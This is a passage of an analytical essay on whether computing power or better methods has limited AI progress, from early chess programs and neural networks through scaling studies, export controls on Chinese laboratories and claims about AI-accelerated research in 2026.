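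The two studies disagree about chess partly because they measure different things. Programmers usually improve their software to suit faster machines, and Thompson and colleagues acknowledge that their figures include these improvements. Grace tried to separate software gains from hardware gains. She found, for example, that one version of the program Rybka was about 200 points stronger than an earlier version on equivalent hardware. When a Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, the average program gained only 120 points.

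There is also the statistical problem that chess programs and computers both improved steadily for sixty years, and any two things that rise steadily will correlate closely. In Thompson and colleagues' data, the calendar year alone accounts for 88% of the variation in the computing power that chess programs used. Anything else that grew over those years, such as the number of ideas programmers had tried, might therefore have fitted the programs' ratings about as well.

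The researchers checked this by testing whether bigger jumps in computing power went with bigger jumps in performance. In Go they still did, though the share explained by computing power fell to 24%. In chess that share fell to 3%, and the gain from a tenfold increase in computing power fell from 242 points to 93. Thompson and colleagues point out that this test is strict, because programmers may need time to make use of a new machine. They rely more on direct experiments. For example, the US weather service can let a forecast that normally takes one hour to compute run for two, to see whether a computer twice as fast would improve it.

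Even an accurate estimate of compute's share of progress would not identify the binding constraint. Suppose progress equals the square root of the product of compute and software, so that 1% more of either helps equally. If compute grows a million-fold and software improves fourfold, progress grows 2,000-fold, with a factor of 1,000 from compute and a factor of two from software. On a logarithmic scale, compute gets 91% of the credit because it grew faster, but at every point 1% more software would have helped as much as 1% more compute.

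A scarce input can also get too little credit. The speed of AI programs hardly changed between 1960 and 1990, so speed would get almost no credit for whatever progress AI made. Yet Moravec thought the shortage of computing power did the most harm in those years. These studies are good evidence against both the view that only compute mattered and the view that it hardly mattered, but they can't show which input was scarcest.

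### Old methods on a graphics card

Neural networks offer a cleaner test, because researchers had the basic methods long before they had fast computers. In 1958, Frank Rosenblatt complained that the burden on an ordinary computer "soon becomes excessive" as a network gets more connections. *Deep Learning's Diminishing Returns* (Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues, 2021) quotes his complaint and estimates that computers became about ten million times faster before researchers returned to these networks in the late 2000s.

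In 2010, many researchers thought that plain backpropagation failed in networks with many layers, and they used more complicated methods to avoid the problem. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition* (2010), Cireşan, Meier and colleagues in Switzerland tested whether these networks just needed more training, and therefore faster computing.

They trained five plain networks on a graphics card to recognize handwritten digits, using a standard set with 60,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. Almost everything else in their method was old. They used ordinary backpropagation, a type of unit from the 1990s and simple random starting values. They also stretched and rotated the training images slightly before each pass, using techniques other researchers had published in 2003.

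The best network misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, a new record. It had 12 million adjustable connections and took 114.5 hours to train on the graphics card. An ordinary processor, about 40 times slower, would have needed roughly six months. Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware may matter more than progress in algorithms, though they expected the most successful future methods to combine both. *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), a history by group member Jürgen Schmidhuber, also attributes the record mainly to computing power.

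This is the best evidence before 2012 that compute was the binding constraint, because compute changed so much more than anything else. The extra compute even made up for a lack of data, since the network rarely saw the same distorted image twice. But the network made only a few fewer mistakes than earlier groups, which had got down to 39 and 40 with more complicated methods. The improvement is larger compared with a plain 2003 network with a single hidden layer, which made 70 mistakes.

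Researchers were short of programming tools as well as chips. Until 2007, anyone who wanted to train a network on a graphics card had to express the calculation as drawing operations. That year the chipmaker Nvidia released CUDA, which let people program the cards in a language much like C. As with Moravec's Connection Machine, the processors were of limited use until people could program them easily.

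### What changed in 2012

Two years later, a neural network from Geoffrey Hinton's group at the University of Toronto won a contest to recognise objects in photographs from the ImageNet collection, a result that convinced most of the field. Its error rate was 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up, according to lecture slides from the University of Waterloo.

This time compute, data and methods all changed together. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton, 2012) describes a network with 60 million parameters trained on 1.3 million labelled images, compared with 7,291 for LeCun's 1989 digit network. Training took five or six days on two graphics cards. The network also used simpler units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. In a test included in a copy of the paper on Tencent Cloud, a small network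 with these units learned six times as fast as one with the older kind.

LeCun, who had developed this type of network, gave most of the credit to speed. In an email that Grace quotes, he called the method his "good old convolutional net" with a few tricks, and said that a very efficient program for graphics cards had made the difference. The group could train a network in about a week and spent eight months trying improvements, which is enough time for about 35 consecutive training runs on one machine. If an ordinary processor was 40 times slower, as in the Swiss experiment, a single run would have taken about 40 weeks, longer than the entire eight months.

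Memory also limited the size of the network. According to the paper, 1.2 million images were enough to train networks too big for a single graphics card, so the group split its network between two.

However, the other teams in the contest had the same images and could have bought the same two graphics cards for about $1,000. They lost mainly because they used different methods. A slightly faster computer would have helped Hinton's group, but most of its rivals needed a reason to try neural networks.

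### Hinton's list

Hinton has given his own explanation of why backpropagation disappointed people before. The University of Waterloo slides summarise it in four points:

- the sets of labelled data were thousands of times too small
- the computers were millions of times too slow
- researchers set the starting weights badly
- they used the wrong type of nonlinearity, which is the rule that turns a unit's input into its output

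Hinton's numbers are only impressions. In *The ups and downs of back propagation*, a lecture from his 2012 course, he said that computers had been thousands of times too slow and data sets hundreds of times too small. His estimate for compute therefore grew a thousandfold between this version and the later one. His earlier estimate for data fits the history better, since the 2012 network learned from about 180 times as many images as LeCun's did in 1989.

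Two of the four faults, the starting weights and the type of unit, had nothing to do with compute or data. If the starting weights are too small, the signals that correct the network shrink at every layer. If each layer halves them, only about a thousandth is left after ten layers. Better starting weights and simpler units require almost no extra computation, so researchers in 1990 could have used both on their computers if they had known about them. Karpathy re-ran the 1989 network with simpler units and a few other changes, and it did better, which suggests that such ideas would have helped.

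The Swiss group kept the old type of unit and the simple starting weights, but its networks worked despite these faults because they could train for so long. Compute and better methods could each make up for a lack of the other, which makes it harder to call either the one thing that was missing.

Hinton's figures also fit the claim that computing power was historically necessary better than the claim that it was the binding constraint. If computers in 1986 were thousands of times too slow for neural networks to do well, doubling their speed would have made little difference.

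### A verdict for each period

From 1960 to 1990, compute was probably the binding constraint in robot vision and top-level chess. Researchers in both fields worked hard to get more of it, and chess programs improved when they did. Nobody has shown that compute was the binding constraint in reasoning or language. Programs in those areas lacked knowledge, and a computer two or three times as fast would not have supplied it. Moravec was therefore right about his own field but went too far in applying the claim to AI as a whole.

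From 1990 to about 2005, compute still mattered a great deal in robotics, but in other fields data mattered too. In two studies of speech recognition that Grace cites, errors fell by the same amount each time the amount of training speech grew by a given factor. Information extraction improved only slowly despite much faster computers, so a lack of better methods was probably the greater constraint there.

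From about 2006 to 2012, compute was very likely the binding constraint for the few groups already training deep networks, at least once they had a large set of labelled images. The 2010 record and the Toronto group's need to split its network between two graphics cards are strong evidence of this. Most other AI researchers could have afforded the same hardware by 2012, and their belief that neural networks were a dead end held them back more than a lack of compute did.

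## Testing whether computing power has been the binding constraint since 2012

Since 2012, AI companies have used more compute almost every year, but they have also hired more researchers, gathered more data and found better methods. Because all of these grew together, comparing early systems with late ones can't show which input mattered most. A fairer test has four steps:

1. Compare models that share the same methods and data but used different amounts of compute. This measures what extra compute is worth.
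2. Compare models of different ages, allowing for the compute each one used. This measures what better methods are worth.
3. Check whether better methods help more when there is more compute. If they do, the first two results don't simply add up.
4. Look for an event that changed the supply of compute and little else.

### Why a simple division of credit fails

Compute, methods and money reinforce one another. A company with more compute can run more experiments, which lead to better methods. Better models bring in customers and investors, who pay for more compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models these loops. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems.

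One of their formulas describes an extreme case, in which better methods work only on large enough computers. Capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the methods and T is the training compute. The table applies the formula to invented numbers, with both inputs starting at 1.

| What grows tenfold | A | T | Capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Methods only | 10 | 1 | 1 |
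| Compute only | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 | 100 |

Suppose more compute alone would raise capability tenfold, better methods alone would not raise it at all, and the two together raise it a hundredfold. Counting compute first credits it with a factor of 10 and methods with the other 10, while counting methods first credits compute with the full factor of 100. Both calculations are valid, because there is no single correct way to divide the gain between compute and methods.

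The binding-constraint question still has an answer because it concerns small changes from a given starting point. In this example, when methods are ahead of compute, 1% more compute raises capability by about 2%, and better methods add nothing.

### How fast training compute has grown

Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute of notable AI models has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. The compute a dollar buys has recently grown only about 1.5-fold a year. Most of the growth must therefore have come from companies spending more on each model, by a factor of roughly three every year.

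After 2012, researchers got most of their extra compute by persuading someone to pay for it, whereas Moravec had pictured them waiting for cheaper computers.

Training compute figures since 2024 are scarce because companies keep them secret. The main exception came in December 2026, when Kaplan disclosed that most of that year's Claude models, including some of the most capable models in the world, were trained with less than 10^26 operations. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute (IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026)). According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the total includes the later stages of training as well as the first.

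That is well below the earlier trend. Training GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10^23 operations in 2020. At four- to fivefold growth a year, a training run would use between 10^27 and 5 × 10^27 operations in 2026. A model trained with 10^26 operations implies growth of only about 2.6-fold a year. However, a commenter on backslashN's post pointed out that "most" does not rule out that Anthropic's largest models used more.

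### Where the estimate of sixfold a year comes from

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated that better methods cut the training compute needed for a given level of ability about sixfold a year. Albanie, whose letter revived interest in Moravec, is a co-author.

They first needed a single scale of ability, because most benchmarks, or standard tests, become too easy within a few years. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks to estimate each model's capability and each benchmark's difficulty. On the resulting scale, a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score about 50% on it. GPT-4 rates 1.60 and GPT-5 rates 2.65. The best available models improved by about 0.55 a year.

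They then assumed that capability depends on training compute in this way:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

In this formula, ln is the natural logarithm, k measures how much extra compute adds to capability, and b stands for everything else, which Ho and colleagues treat as the quality of the methods. To estimate k, they compared models that shared the same recipe but differed in compute. They had enough data for three families of Meta models: LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each. The average k was 0.168, so ten times as much compute adds about 0.39 to capability.

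With k fixed, subtracting the contribution of compute from each model's capability leaves b. Among the best models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year. Matching one year's rise through compute alone would take e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, times as much compute.

By these figures, methods accounted for 0.30 of the 0.55 gained each year, slightly more than half. But the result depends heavily on k. The last column of the table shows each estimate of the yearly gain from methods divided by 0.55.

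| Models used to estimate k | k | Yearly gain from methods | Yearly fall in compute needed | Methods' share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.30 | 5-fold | 55% |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 4-fold | 47% |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.40 | 20-fold | 73% |
| All models with known compute | 0.22 | 0.21 | 2.7-fold | 38% |

Given the statistical error in the first three rows, the yearly fall could be anywhere from 1-fold (no fall) to 50-fold. The last row uses more data but probably overstates the contribution of compute, because models with more compute also tended to have newer methods. Ho and colleagues also looked directly for models that matched earlier ones with less compute, and found yearly reductions of between 2-fold and 400-fold, with a median of about 10-fold.

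The estimate also assumes that k never changes, so that a better method helps as much in a small training run as in a huge one. Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test this assumption, and the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues suggest that it is false.

Errors in the compute figures also affect the estimated rate of improvement. Suppose outsiders estimated the training compute of one year's models correctly but overestimated that of models released three years later tenfold. They would have missed a tenfold reduction in compute over three years, or about 2.2-fold a year, and the true rate would be about 13-fold a year rather than sixfold. If McCandlish is right that outsiders overestimate Anthropic's compute, methods may have improved faster than the sixfold figure implies.

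Cunningham and colleagues cite other estimates of the yearly saving, ranging from 1.5-fold for the first stage of training in small runs to tenfold for the whole training process. They also note that the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, fell 700-fold by 2026, or about 2.5-fold a year.

### Compute for experiments and compute for the final run

Two leading companies gave apparently opposite explanations for their recent progress. Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had contributed most to the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Google DeepMind attributed the above-trend score of its Gemini 4 Argon model to more compute and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (October 2026).

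Both can be right, because most of a company's research compute doesn't go into the models it releases. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that in 2024 OpenAI used only 10% of its research compute for final training runs. The rest went to experiments and unreleased models. Estimates for Chinese companies are similar.

A company might have 10^27 operations a year for research and use 10^26 of them on the final run. The next year its research compute doubles, but the final run stays at 10^26. The company can now do more than twice as many experiments, and these lead to methods that make the new model much better. Someone who looks only at the final run will credit the whole improvement to algorithms, even though the company's research compute doubled. Kaplan's article is consistent with this example, since it also calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

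The statements are therefore compatible, but this doesn't show that experiments explain the difference. Neither company has published how much its experimental compute grew, and the two may have made progress in different ways.

The distinction also affects claims about AI doing research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's work on research probably caused most of the speed-up (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check this.

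Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an article written by an AI model, reports an objection that would cut METR's figure for AI's contribution from 80% to 44% and credit compute with 36%. The objection assumes that progress equals research labour to the power 0.55 times research compute to the power 0.45. If AI makes researchers three times as productive, they will have three times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company will give them three times the compute. Compute then deserves 45% of the credit for the combined effect. This split assumes that the price of compute stays the same as the company buys more. If the price rises steeply, AI deserves more of the credit.

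The blog series *nostalgebraist's Shortform* gives a simpler explanation. OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which learn by trial and error to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's progress roughly doubled in speed in late 2025. Anthropic may therefore have sped up because it adopted the same method a year later, with little help from AI systems doing research. The public data are too sparse to show which explanation is right.

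### How far researchers can replace compute

If extra researchers can easily make up for a lack of compute, compute is unlikely to hold the field back for long. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure this with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Over that period, compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. A company that could easily replace researchers with compute should have shifted strongly towards compute.

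One version of their model counts raw compute and gives an elasticity of substitution of about 2.6, which would mean that compute and researchers can easily replace each other. The other counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the leading models, and gives an elasticity of about zero, which would mean that neither can replace the other.

An invented example shows how the same facts can produce both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by buying a hundred times as much compute per researcher. The elasticity is then log 100 / log 10 = 2. But suppose the leading models have also become a hundred times larger. A full-size experiment now costs ten times as much relative to wages, and the company runs the same number per researcher as before. Measured in experiments, the price changed tenfold and the mix of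 inputs didn't change, so the elasticity is zero.

Which version is right depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. Raw compute is the right measure if small experiments are good enough, but the number of large experiments matters more when an idea has to be tried near full size. Each version is probably right for some ideas. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and suggest that companies could settle the question by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute.

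They also use a standard result from economics. If a company spends its budget as well as possible, the share it spends on an input equals the percentage gain in research from 1% more of that input. By one estimate they cite, researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of developing leading models. If nearly all the rest went on compute, 1% more compute would help about twice as much as 1% more researchers.

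The same result complicates the binding-constraint claim, because a company that could gain by moving a dollar from salaries to chips would do so until a dollar was worth the same in either place. No input is binding, when compared at equal cost, for a well-run company that can buy everything freely. Compute can be the binding constraint only if something stops companies from buying as much as they want, or if they misjudge its value.

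AI agents provide some evidence about what happens when compute is available but ideas are not. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which recent models tried to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had just published. The agents could run experiments with thousands of dollars' worth of computing, but the best achieved only 15% of the human technique's gains. In another test, agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. They found some improvements cheaply but made almost no more progress after spending a few thousand dollars, so better ideas would have helped them more than extra compute.

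But AI agents also turn compute into research labour. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. As such agents get better at finding ideas, it makes less sense to treat researchers and compute as separate inputs.

### Methods that pay only at scale

Some of the progress that people credit to methods would have helped little without more compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with "mixture of experts", a design in which only a few parts of a network process each word. In his invented numbers, the design cuts the compute needed by a factor of 1.1 for a training run of 10^20 operations and by a factor of 4 for one of 10^25.

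Davidson argues that this matters little if companies measure their progress every few months. His numbers support this. If the benefit grows steadily, each tenfold increase in compute raises it by about 30%. Training compute that grows 4.5-fold a year rises by less than half in three months, which would raise the benefit by only about 4%. But training compute has grown by a factor of many millions since 2012, so a large part of the apparent gain from methods over that period may come from using those methods with more compute.

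Companies also had little reason to look for methods that suit small computers. Cunningham and colleagues think researchers might have found more such methods if compute had stopped growing. The pattern since 2012 is therefore good evidence that the methods people chose needed compute, but weaker evidence that no other methods were possible.

### Chinese laboratories under export controls

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most powerful AI chips to China, though it has changed the rules several times. These restrictions are the closest thing to an experiment on the supply of compute, because Chinese companies kept their researchers, their money and their access to published methods.

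Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. Compute is a binding constraint in the strict sense for a company in that position, because it would spend more on chips if it were allowed to.

Even so, the effect on results has been modest. In early 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by seven months on average since 2023. They were still some months behind late that year.

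The figures of Ho and colleagues give a rough estimate of the compute gap that would produce this lag. At 0.55 a year, seven months of progress comes to 0.32 on their scale. A company with equally good methods would fall that far behind if it had about a seventh of the training compute, since e^(0.32/k) is about 7 when k is 0.168. With their other values of k, the fraction ranges from about a quarter to a fifteenth. If Chinese companies had much less compute than this, they must have made up the difference some other way.

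One possibility is distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, which lets a company benefit from compute that somebody else paid for. In September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, of distilling American models on an industrial scale (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...*). According to Reuters's *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (November 2026), one US official said Washington considered distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

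Distillation makes the lag a poor measure of how much compute matters. If American companies had faced the same shortage, there would have been no stronger models to copy, and everyone might have progressed more slowly. The shortage was also less severe than the rules suggest, because smugglers have brought some restricted chips into China and Chinese companies can rent computers abroad. But some of the lag may come from weaker methods or data. The comparison shows that a company with less compute need not fall years behind while others have plenty, but not how fast the whole field would have moved with less.

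### Electricity, money and data

A company that can't get electricity or chips is short of compute, so these are causes of a compute shortage, though they are sometimes described as separate constraints. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI computing power is growing about 3.3-fold a year. They also report that local opposition led developers to cancel at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. If such opposition slows construction, compute will become scarcer however much money companies have.

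Money also limits the supply of compute. If a dollar buys 1.5 times as much compute each year, spending must rise about 2.2-fold a year for compute to grow 3.3-fold. AI companies' revenue has grown fast enough, at about threefold a year, but investors still pay for much of the spending and could stop long before the chips run out.

Data is a rival to computing power as the binding constraint, because more computers can't fully replace it. Cunningham and colleagues quote the AI researcher Beren Millidge's view that "most algorithmic progress is data progress", by which he means work such as filtering out poor text and preparing better examples for the later stages of training. If he is right, much of what Ho and colleagues count as better methods is better data. Filtering may be a one-time gain, but companies can keep producing new examples and exercises. AI systems can help make them, so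 the supply of useful data also depends partly on computing power.

### The binding constraint at each stage

From 2012 to about 2017, computing power was probably not the main constraint for most researchers. Many groups could have afforded ten times the computing power used by the winner of the 2012 image contest. They needed large collections of labelled data and designs that could make good use of bigger computers. For language, such a design arrived only in 2017, with the transformer.

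The case that computing power was the binding constraint is strongest for **about 2018 to 2023**. OpenAI built GPT-3 on almost the same design as GPT-2 but made it more than a hundred times as large, and it could do many things that GPT-2 could not. The training text was already on the internet, and any company with enough money could copy the method. By 2023 companies were waiting months for Nvidia's best chips, as one would expect if they wanted more compute than they could buy.

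**In 2024 and 2025**, a new method often helped more than a larger training run. In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.5, which it described as its largest model. Ho and colleagues rate it at 2.09, below the 2.16 they give o1-mini, a small reasoning model that OpenAI had released five months earlier. Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer, and many of the benchmarks test mathematics and logic, which are their strengths. But the comparison is still hard to explain if training compute was what OpenAI most lacked. Progress across the industry also roughly doubled in speed from the spring of 2024, a few months before the first reasoning models, so they can't account for all of the increase.

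**In 2026**, the leading companies seem to have been short of both research compute and good ideas, and the public evidence doesn't show which was scarcer. One Anthropic researcher told METR that they were now "only bottlenecked on ideas & compute", no longer on writing code. But METR expected no serious shortage of compute for experiments over the following year. Compute was more clearly the constraint for Chinese companies, because export controls kept them from buying the chips they wanted.
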